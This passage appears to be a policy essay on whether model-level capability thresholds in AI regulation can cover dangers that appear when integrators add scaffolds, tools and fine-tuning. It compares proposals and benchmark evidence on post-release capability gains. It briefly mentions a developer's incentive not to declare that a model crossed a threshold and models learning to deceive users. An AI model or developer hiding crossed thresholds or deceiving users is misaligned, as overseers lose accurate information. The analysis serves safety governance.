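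Better information from developers would help only a little. The AI Act requires them to give integrators documentation on a model's intended tasks, technical details and training data, but the Commission's list of what this documentation includes omits the results of dangerous-capability tests.

Separating the duty to report from the duty to test would work better. The integrator would report what it had combined and provide a working copy of the system. The developer, a government institute or an approved laboratory would test the system with the less restricted model. The integrator would still have to wait for the result and act on it. This would use what the integrator knows without requiring it to become an expert in biological weapons, although somebody would have to pay for enough testers to prevent long queues.

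It also matters who receives these reports, because developers compete with their customers. Cursor compares Composer 2.5 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell coding tools. If a company in Cursor's position built on one of their hosted models, its reports would describe its best ideas to a rival, and the rival could call an inconvenient product unsafe. Developers might also ban modifications if the law held them responsible for the results.

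A report to a public authority is therefore safer for competition than a report to the developer, and the scheme in Williams and colleagues relies on reports to an authority. The authority could tell the developer only what it needs to protect its other customers. A developer that refused access on safety grounds could be required to give its reasons to the same authority, which would also hear the integrator's side.

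Such an authority would also have to be willing to use its powers. So far, the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to keep doing so, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. That can work with a few dozen large developers that want to stay on good terms with their regulator, but the office would have to identify thousands of integrators before it could hold such discussions with them.

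## The case against using the model as the unit

Wider safety margins, reassessment, monitoring and duties on integrators all keep the model threshold and are meant to compensate for what it misses. Some critics think using a model threshold at all is a mistake. They argue that if ordinary parts can combine into a dangerous system, testing one part cannot show whether the whole is safe.

These critics disagree on a replacement, and their proposals would have quite different consequences for the same integrator. Suppose a small security firm combines a mid-range coding model, a free vulnerability scanner, an email program and a retry loop, and sells the result to hospitals to test their own defences. The system can break into poorly maintained servers with almost no supervision, although the model's developer had found the model below every threshold.

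### Safety depends on the setting

The most direct statement of this view is AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their argument, which is mainly about misuse, has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on how and where someone uses it.
2. The model often lacks that information, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it.
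3. A model therefore cannot refuse the harmful requests without also refusing many harmless ones.
4. So developers cannot prevent misuse by changing the model alone, and most defences have to be somewhere else.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask someone to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too. Disinformation poses much the same problem. They cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did, so a model that never wrote a false sentence could still be useful to a propagandist.

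They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help. The second step can also be challenged, because a developer can obtain some of the missing information. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving answers that could be used for good or harm only to verified users, although the security firm would pass such a check.

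The argument works better against refusals than against thresholds. Testers can measure what a model can help someone do without knowing any user's purpose. To reach thresholds, the critics also have to show that capability depends on the setting. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a similar point about alignment, roughly whether a system behaves as people intend. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

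B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold (including prompts and tools) and C is the setting, including the users and whoever oversees them. Suppose one clinic passes questions about drug interactions straight to a model, while another makes the same model ask about allergies and current medicines first. The two clinics get different behaviour from identical weights, so no test of M alone can distinguish them.

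Defenders of thresholds need only an upper bound, meaning the most dangerous result anyone is likely to get from the model with any available scaffold. Testing with a margin tries to estimate that bound, which makes sense even though the model alone does not determine the result. But the estimate is only as good as the testers' list of scaffolds, and a scaffold that helps one model may do nothing for another.

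Narayanan and Kapoor would replace the judgement of a model at release with defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Outside teams would build the strongest attack systems they could, to give defenders early warning. Developers have little reason to do this well, because a developer that built a powerful hacking system from its own model would have to admit that it could not stop others from doing the same.

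*AI as Normal Technology* also proposes requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests collecting usage data from firms that host or distribute models.

Under this approach, the security firm would not need anyone's approval. If it rented the model, the host would have to watch for misuse. If it ran its own copy, it would probably count as a host itself. The hospitals would depend mostly on their own defences and on whether an outside team had already built something similar. A team might well have done so, since the parts were so ordinary.

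### Rules for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept that frontier developers need special rules, but they would attach the rules to the company rather than to its models. The rules might apply to a firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose models. They compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators approve drugs individually because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it ships because of something its maker does.

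Much of their case is against laws that apply only to models above a training compute threshold, such as California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which does better on many tasks the longer it runs. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Dozens of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, and a compute threshold would miss all of them.

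Two of their objections also apply to capability thresholds. They imagine a developer with one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but has no dangerous biological data, and a weaker model that has such data. Each might pass its own test, and the danger would come from using them together. They also warn that a law that applied only to models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

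A covered company might instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capability greatly. Connecting an old model to new tools could count as much as releasing a new one, so nobody would have to argue about whether the company had "substantially modified" a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, from disclosure alone to oversight like that of nuclear plants.

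This would deal well with systems that large developers build themselves. It would do much less about integrators, as a few invented firms show.

| Invented firm | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations? | Spends over $1 billion a year on developing models? |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer that releases only small reasoning models | No | Yes |
| Frugal developer that trains one very large model for $300 million | Yes | No |
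| Integrator that spends $2 billion retraining other firms' models | Depends on how the law counts | Yes |
| The security firm, which spends $5 million on scaffolds | No | No |

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers only work intended to develop or train models, so a firm could apparently spend any amount on scaffolds without falling under the law. They offer the wording as an illustration, and a legislature could add scaffolds to it, but any spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups would also exempt the security firm.

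They have a good answer to companies that might split their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one. They admit that, beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, they have no very good answer for a world in which firms well behind the frontier can build dangerous systems.

The expert group behind the California report similarly cautioned that thresholds based on a developer's properties "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, also prefer to regulate models, because they think the special risks come from the models' characteristics and not from their creators, who vary considerably.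 They would use compute as a first filter and add capability evaluations, which track risk more closely. Some of the rules might also have to cover models derived from the original.

Arnold and Bernardo stress that lawmakers must keep updating any such threshold, and this has proved hard. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, which dates from 2023. The Commission had not committed to changing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger has an advantage here, because company spending probably changes more slowly than the technology.

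Lawmakers can also combine a revenue test with a compute threshold, as California did in SB 53. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the law has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for models and a $500 million revenue test for its heavier duties. A small integrator falls below both thresholds.

### Rules for uses

Use-based rules apply to whoever uses an AI system for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, regardless of the model inside it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bipartisan draft in the US Congress, would leave states mainly with such rules. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), states could not regulate the development of models for three years but could still regulate how people deploy AI systems. The draft's own binding requirements would apply to large developers and, according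 to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, would include outside audits.

A rule about uses still works when a product combines a model with other components, because the rule applies to the finished system. It also places the duty directly on the integrator. If the law listed automated hacking tools as a regulated use, the security firm would have to assess its product before selling it to any hospital, and the developer's test result would not excuse the firm from doing so.

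The list is hard to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can foresee the uses of such a general technology, and they give an example of a definition that is too broad. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have covered any AI decision with a material effect on someone's access to a job. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

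A narrow list has the opposite problem. The security firm's declared use is good, but the danger comes from someone who steals the system and does not intend to file an assessment. Some problems arise before anyone uses the model. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users have little chance of noticing, and they may be the victims.

### Time to prepare

Other critics would keep testing models but use the results differently. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts by noting that training each new best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip in a couple of years.

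Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks describe a fixed level of ability, so a government that wanted to keep that ability scarce would have to control more and more people, with less and less success. Toner would use the delay before it spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer:

adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of first clear forecast

During the buffer, governments and companies would prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. They might help operators of power grids rework their security, build new AI abilities into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasting starts the buffer earlier, and keeping the most capable models private for a while delays its end. Toner supports both. She thinks the buffer has already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

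Composition can shorten the buffer without warning. Suppose a developer finds a new hacking ability in January and expects open-weight models to match it in twelve months, while hospitals need nine months to replace their weakest systems. In March someone publishes a scaffold that gives existing open models the same ability. The buffer has lasted two months, seven fewer than the hospitals need. Toner acknowledges that new techniques could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking, and that her strategy might then fail.

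The buffer between the frontier and publicly available capabilities may be short anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan put it at a few months at most in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting models is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough in cheap training could remove. They prefer resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, because it spreads defences across society.

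Their main precedent is software that searches for security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years and have been free to download. Defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early internet attacks did a lot of damage before defences caught up, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and wrote that it "must become central".

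Resilience has one large advantage in dealing with composition, because defenders do not need to know how an attacker's system works. A well-maintained server resists the security firm's product regardless of which models the product contains or who is using it. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* makes the same case for biology. If a weapon still requires DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and controlled materials, governments can control those things even when the safeguards on models fail. Relying on resilience would place no new duties on the security firm.

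Getting all this done is the hard part, because it takes money, laws and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is poor at such work, which helps explain why restrictions on a few companies look tempting. Some private money is available. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, but the term is so vague that it is hard to know how much will be spent on things like a hospital's servers.

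### How defenders of thresholds can reply

Defenders of thresholds can point out that the developer's release decision is the last one that covers every later use of a model. This is a strong objection to relying on rules for uses, because regulators would have to find thousands of integrators one at a time. It also limits the argument from context, because a developer can still decide whether to publish the weights even if the model cannot recognise a phishing email. AI as Normal Technology counts the ability to monitor queries as a possible safety advantage of closed models.

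The same reply does not work against entity-based regulation, which binds the same developer and can cover the same decision. It holds against resilience only while the developer is ahead, because once a rival publishes a comparable model, the first developer's decision no longer determines what attackers can use.

Governments might still make decisions about individual models if thresholds were dropped. The policy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. With a published threshold, developers at least know what the decision depends on.

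Another reply is that some harms are too sudden or severe to leave to use-based rules. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* attributes a substantial part of the expected deaths from biological misuse to rare events that kill enormous numbers of people. To use invented figures, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people means 10,000 expected deaths a year. Punishing the attacker afterwards would not save the victims, and a person planning such an attack would probably ignore the rules. This seems to be a decisive reason not to rely on use-based rules alone.

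Severity is a weaker objection to resilience, because measures such as DNA screening work before an attack succeeds. These measures may not be enough if they take longer to build than the buffer lasts. In that case, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) seems right to present adaptation as a complement to limits on which systems companies develop and how those systems spread. The objection does not apply to entity-based rules, since they too can require precautions before release.

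Defenders can also keep the threshold as a signal while giving up the claim that a model below it is safe. This largely answers Toner's argument and the argument from context, because both imply a need for early warning, and a threshold sets out in advance what to look for. A company under entity-based regulation could include the result in its regular reports. The signal is less useful for use-based rules, because a finding about a model does not identify which integrator is doing something dangerous.

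Developers may also be more honest about crossed thresholds if a threshold serves as a signal rather than a gate. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself came to think this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. A developer has less to lose by announcing a crossed threshold if the main consequence is that other people start to prepare.

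But a threshold provides a useful warning only when a model crosses it. The security firm's model never crossed it, so the developer's result gave the hospitals no reason to hurry. They would have had a warning only if someone had already connected the model to a scanner and let it try again.

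## How much capability others add after release

The security firm's finished system could break into servers, although the underlying model had stayed below every threshold. If third parties usually add only a little capability after release, a developer can cover the increase with a modest safety margin and has little need for triggers, monitors or rules for integrators. If they often add a lot, a margin wide enough to cover it would put most capable models over the threshold.

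Researchers have measured how much tools, scaffolds, further training and computing time improve finished models, nearly always on harmless tasks such as puzzles, mathematics and software repair. The results vary enormously, partly because studies use different baselines. An outside system may beat the bare model by a wide margin but the developer's own best product by very little. A higher score may also come simply from more computing time, so comparisons need to account for how much each system used.

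### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more compute a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement without the added technique. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train an unenhanced model to the enhanced model's score.

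Toolformer, for example, is a small language model that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10^22). The gain on these tests was therefore equivalent to increasing Toolformer's training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 percent as much compute as the original training.

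The same tools helped much less on other tasks. Toolformer's gain was above 7 on question answering, but it gained nothing on translation, even though it could call a translation system. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of about 9 on some mathematics tests, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with more recent models. Combining techniques could increase the gain. On two mathematics tests, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned data gave a gain above 67, and adding a majority vote over many answers raised it above 2,000.

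Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and do not have high confidence in any single estimate. Their unit also doesn't work when the model alone cannot do a task at all, as with an agent that ran chemistry experiments through a robot. This is a problem for capability thresholds, which are mostly about abilities a model does not yet have. The main studies from 2025 and 2026 report scores and costs instead.

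### Pipelines built on public models

Some of the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the start-up Poetiq that they verified on puzzles withheld from the public. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent alone, at $0.81 a puzzle, and 54 percent inside Poetiq's pipeline, at $31 a puzzle.

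According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the pipeline has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs it, and has the model fix any errors. The software example used the same kind of test runner and retry loop. The pipeline then combines the results of several independent runs.

Google also had its own long-reasoning product, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45 percent at $77.16 a puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq's system scored 23 points above the bare Gemini 3 Pro but only 9 above Google's best result, at about 40 percent of Deep Think's price. A tester who used Deep Think as the reference would have needed a much smaller margin for later gains than one who used Gemini 3 Pro.

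Another pipeline combined GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, from three developers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the pipeline scored 72.9 percent at $38.90 a puzzle, compared with 54.2 percent for the best single model at the time. The survey suggests that the models reason in complementary ways. That may be right, but the comparison does not separate the benefit of mixing models from that of the pipeline around them.

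*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, is more informative about which models gain most, because it tests three models with the same pipeline and prompts. For each puzzle, the pipeline keeps a population of candidate programs, scores them on the example grids, and has the model write variations on the better ones. It stops when it has two good solutions or after 16 rounds.

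| Model | Alone | With the pipeline | Points gained | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 12.1% | 34.0% | 21.9 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 27.4 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 7.0 | 59% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the fewest points because it had fewer than 12 left to gain, but the pipeline removed a larger share of its failures than of any other model's. In long tasks where one failure ruins the whole task, removing most of the remaining failures can help more than gaining 20 points from a low base. These puzzles were public, so some may have been in the models' training data, but that would also have raised the models' scores without the pipeline.

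*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports a large improvement in mathematics without tools. Huang and Yang tested three public models on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In their pipeline, the model writes a proof, tries to improve it, and rereads it with instructions to act as a strict examiner and list every error. It then revises the proof and repeats the check. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it has passed five times.

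With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. In the baseline test, each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and chose its own best one for grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 percent, Grok-4 21.4 percent and GPT-5 38.1 percent. Repeated attempts alone would therefore not explain the result, although Huang and Yang did not give the baseline and the pipeline equal computing time. Some of the gain probably came from computing time. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, which is too few for a typical Olympiad problem, and each further step in the pipeline gives it a new allowance.

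The gain held up when MathArena, an independent evaluator, ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students held after Huang and Yang had published their code. The model's score rose from 57.7 to 94.5 percent, enough to move it from 92nd place to third in a field of 434 people. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also announced strong Olympiad results for their own systems, so Huang and Yang may only have been catching up with those companies.

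### Better software or more computing time

More people can reproduce a gain that a third party got from a better program than one it got from more computing time, because anyone can copy the program at almost no cost, while an attacker has to pay for the computing time again on every attempt.

Adding computing time alone has sometimes raised scores only slightly for the amount added. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of grid puzzles, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute, according to a statement by François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, quoted by Willison (2024). That is about 7.4 doublings of compute, so each doubling added about 1.6 points on average.

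The clearest attempt to hold spending constant is *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), which ran Claude Opus 4.8 with four versions of the same scaffold on all 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3. These simple games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and goals by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need.

- With no help in modelling the games, the model scored 79.1 at a total cost of about $5,660.
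- When it could write its own simulator of a game, it scored 85.4 for $7,270.
- When it could ask a helper agent to write the simulator, it scored 88.5 for $5,780.
- When the scaffold automatically called the helper after every wrong prediction, it scored 83.1 for $8,030.

The on-request helper added 9.4 points for about 2 percent more money, so nearly all of that gain came from better software. Automatic repair produced more accurate simulators but worse play, and it cost the most of the four. Lehmann and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs. The 9.4-point gain held up when they checked whether it depended on a few particular games, but the smaller gains of the other two versions did not clearly hold up.

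GPT-5.6 Sol's baseline on the public ARC-AGI-3 games depends heavily on the settings used. It scored 13.3 percent with the benchmark's official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game from its memory. OpenAI turned on two standard settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises the history when it grows too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the score rose to 38.3 percent while the model wrote a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet accepted these settings as fair because they are available to every customer.

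GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 100 in the Tycho scaffold, 62 points above OpenAI's own figure. Lehmann and colleagues spent about $4,470 on that run. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an entry by a single programmer, Ryan Brown, who reported 99.9 percent with the same model for $654. Both designs may work better on the public games than on new ones, since Lehmann and colleagues chose among their four versions by their scores on these same 25 games.

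ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for Astra, OpenAI's newer model, on non-public games at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks. The scores at three of these levels are enough to separate the two sources of gain.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
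| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard scaffold, raising the thinking effort from low to maximum added 45 points to the score. With better memory, effort hardly affected the score, and the cost was lower at every effort level. A tester who had varied only the effort would have put Astra's capability at less than two-thirds of its true level.

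With open weights, an integrator can also change how the model runs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) raised a fine-tuned open model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 28.2 to 44.0 without changing its weights. Longer attempts, scheduled to finish before a deadline, gave 7 of the roughly 16 points. Faster text generation and a simpler way of sending requests gave more than 5, and most of the rest came from asking for the program in the same request. These steps mix software improvements with added computing time, because under a time limit faster software leaves more time for reasoning. Each step's gain was measured in a single run, so the breakdown is rough.

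### Scaffolds for software work

Gains look far smaller when researchers compare one good coding scaffold with another. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products with METR's default scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of the resampled comparisons, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

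*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The choice affected token use much more, with some scaffolds using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. An integrator with a fixed budget can therefore make many more attempts with a cheaper scaffold, which is another kind of capability gain.

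Newer scaffolds are not reliably better. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment that ran 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold on 50 software problems, using the same model each time. The success rate ranged from 23 to 39 percent, with no significant upward trend. With so few problems, some of that variation is probably due to chance.

Different baselines help explain why the gains were smaller in the coding comparisons than on the puzzles. Every scaffold in the coding comparisons already lets the model run its code, read the errors and try again, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had no such loop in the ARC-AGI-2 baseline. The first feedback loop seems to bring most of the gain, and later refinements add less. Similarly, in the invented software migration, one retry raised the success rate from 12 to 82 percent, and a second added 16 percentage points.

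Weaker models may depend more on the details of the scaffold. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B in four coding scaffolds, all of which let it act and see the result. The model solved 29 percent of a standard set of 500 software problems in the best scaffold and 8 percent in the worst.

### Additions that fail or do harm

Thangarajah and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an integrator fine-tunes a model in one scaffold and then uses it in another. They tested three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B. SWE-Lego was trained in OpenHands, the most common open scaffold for this purpose. The figures are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

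| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, unmodified | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

Every fine-tuned model did much worse in at least one unfamiliar scaffold than in the one its makers had trained it for. SWE-Lego fell below the unmodified model in OpenCode because it wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode could not read, which an integrator could probably fix. In the other eleven comparisons in the table, the fine-tuned model beat the original, often by a lot. A fourth fine-tuned model, with a different base, also beat its original in all four scaffolds. The losses are therefore mostly drops from a very good score in the familiar scaffold.

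More training can also undo earlier gains. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, replacing one fine-tuned version of the open model with another in an otherwise identical system cut the score from 44.0 to 29.0. This drop almost exactly cancelled the gain from all the changes to how the model was run.

Extra tools have mixed effects too. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the cause of a fault in an online service. They built three sets of tools, which fetched measurements, analysed them and proposed a diagnosis. Adding the diagnostic tools to the other two sets helped three Qwen models but hurt the smallest, Qwen3-8B, which rarely used them. Even the strongest model sometimes abandoned a tool's correct diagnosis after looking at more evidence. It named the faulty service correctly 85.4 percent of the time when it had no special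 tools and wrote its own analysis programs. With only the diagnostic tools, it was correct 82.8 percent of the time and took less than half as long.

Separately trained skills may not work together at all. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) taught small language models simple operations, such as shifting a number's digits or swapping neighbouring ones. It trained a short block of extra input for each operation and left the model unchanged. Given two blocks at once, the models applied both operations correctly at most 7.6 percent of the time on average. When they applied the first operation, wrote down the result and applied the second in a new request, they succeeded 88 to 100 percent of the time.

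This result is partly reassuring, because someone who downloads two add-ons from different authors cannot assume that the pair will do what each does alone. But an integrator who knows about the problem can easily avoid it by splitting the work into two requests, which is one of the most basic things a scaffold does. The experiments also used very artificial tasks and models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about large models.

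Models are so far unreliable at improving their own scaffolds. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, try them on five games and revise them twice. Across 27 attempts, the revisions added 8.4 points on those five games but only 2.8 on 20 games the models had not practised on, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. One revision raised the score on the new games from 29 to 54 at about the same cost, while another lowered it from 44 to 22 but made the system much cheaper to run.

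### Why averages mislead

For a capability threshold, the best attempt matters more than the average one, because integrators can discard their failures. Lehmann and Vahdati found that keeping only the version that did best on the practice games, out of three, raised the average gain from 2.8 to 4.5 points and cut the number of losses from 12 to 5. They devised this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a proper test, but any sensible product developer would follow it.

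Choosing the best version requires a way to compare versions. Every large gain described above came on tasks where feedback was quick and easy to get, such as whether a program crashed or a game level ended. Even the Olympiad pipeline relied on the model's ability to judge proofs fairly well. Chollet and colleagues conclude that current systems can reliably automate a task only if the model has enough knowledge of the field and the task provides verifiable feedback.

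On that view, the results carry over better to cyberattacks than to biological weapons. An attacker can usually see whether a program has gained access to a practice machine, while someone trying to make a pathogen has to wait for slow, expensive laboratory work to learn whether the model's advice was good. Connecting a model to an automated laboratory would weaken that protection by providing some of the missing feedback.

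### Measured gains beside stated margins

Few policies give a number to compare these gains with. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in 2024. The buffer was measured in effective compute, so it is roughly comparable to a compute-equivalent gain. Toolformer's gain of more than 20 was over three times that buffer on the tasks where its tools helped. But the buffer only had to cover gains that testers had missed, and competent testers would have tried giving the model a calculator and a search engine.

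A margin can also be a period of time. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that further development would pose low risk on an "aggressive extrapolation" of its time-horizon trend over six months, but warned that it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. This kind of margin suits the steady progress of new models better than it suits composition, where gains can come all at once. For example, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, Poetiq announced preliminary results on 20 November, and ARC Prize had verified the 54 percent by 9 December, as TechTalks reported.

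The hypothetical developer in the earlier example had a margin of 15 points. Poetiq's 23-point gain over the bare model would have exceeded it, as would Imbue's gains on its two weaker models. The 9-point gap between Poetiq and Deep Think would have fit within it, as would the differences between good coding scaffolds. These comparisons cannot show how wide a real margin should be, because a point on a puzzle test is not a point of dangerous capability. They do suggest that a margin works much better when the test already includes a feedback loop and a working memory. If the testers leave those out, almost no practical margin is wide enough.

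This is somewhat reassuring for defenders of margins, because their approach requires testers to build good scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol is the hard case for them. OpenAI's settings were sensible and far better than the official ones, yet outsiders still added another 62 points. A serious capability test would probably have come closer to the outsiders' result, since OpenAI was trying to correct an unfair comparison, not find the model's limits. A margin would still have had to cover the remaining gap.

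### As developers ship their own scaffolds

Chollet and colleagues expect developers to build general improvements of this kind into their own services, and this has already begun. On ARC-AGI-2, the three-developer pipeline led the best single model by about 19 points in early 2026. By late February, Google's updated Deep Think scored 84.6 percent, well above that pipeline, and Imbue added only 7 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

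Outsiders' lead on ARC-AGI-3 disappeared even faster. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score 62 points above its result with OpenAI's settings, but Astra reached 99.9 percent with OpenAI's settings alone. Lehmann and Vahdati report that the scaffolds Astra built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6 on the public games, so an elaborate scaffold no longer improved the score on these games.

When a model can do alone what used to require a pipeline, the developer's own tests are more likely to reveal the ability before release. But the ability is no less dangerous, and more people can use it because they don't need to know how to build scaffolds.

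Third-party gains also appear to shrink partly because some scores are already near the tests' maximum. No one can add much to a score of 99.9 percent, and a model that scored that high on a dangerous-capability test would already have crossed the threshold. Composition matters most for models that score well below the maximum, where third parties still made large gains in 2026. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 went from 12 to 34 percent at $2.67 a puzzle, which by Imbue's comparison put it ahead of GPT-5.2 at medium effort.

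The gap between developers and outsiders has also reopened when the task changed. In February 2026 developers had nearly caught up with outsiders on grid puzzles, but in July outsiders were far ahead again on games that required memory and exploration. A developer can safely assume that outside gains are fading only if it knows that the next dangerous task will resemble one its own scaffold already handles well.

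## Whether composed capability can be predicted at release

A developer that knows a very large gain is coming can prepare by leaving a wide safety margin, keeping the weights private or adding safeguards early. A gain of a few points can do more harm if it takes a system past a threshold that nobody expected it to reach. Defenders of safety margins think testers can usually predict such gains, while supporters of monitoring think they usually cannot.

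### If models and scaffolds contributed independently

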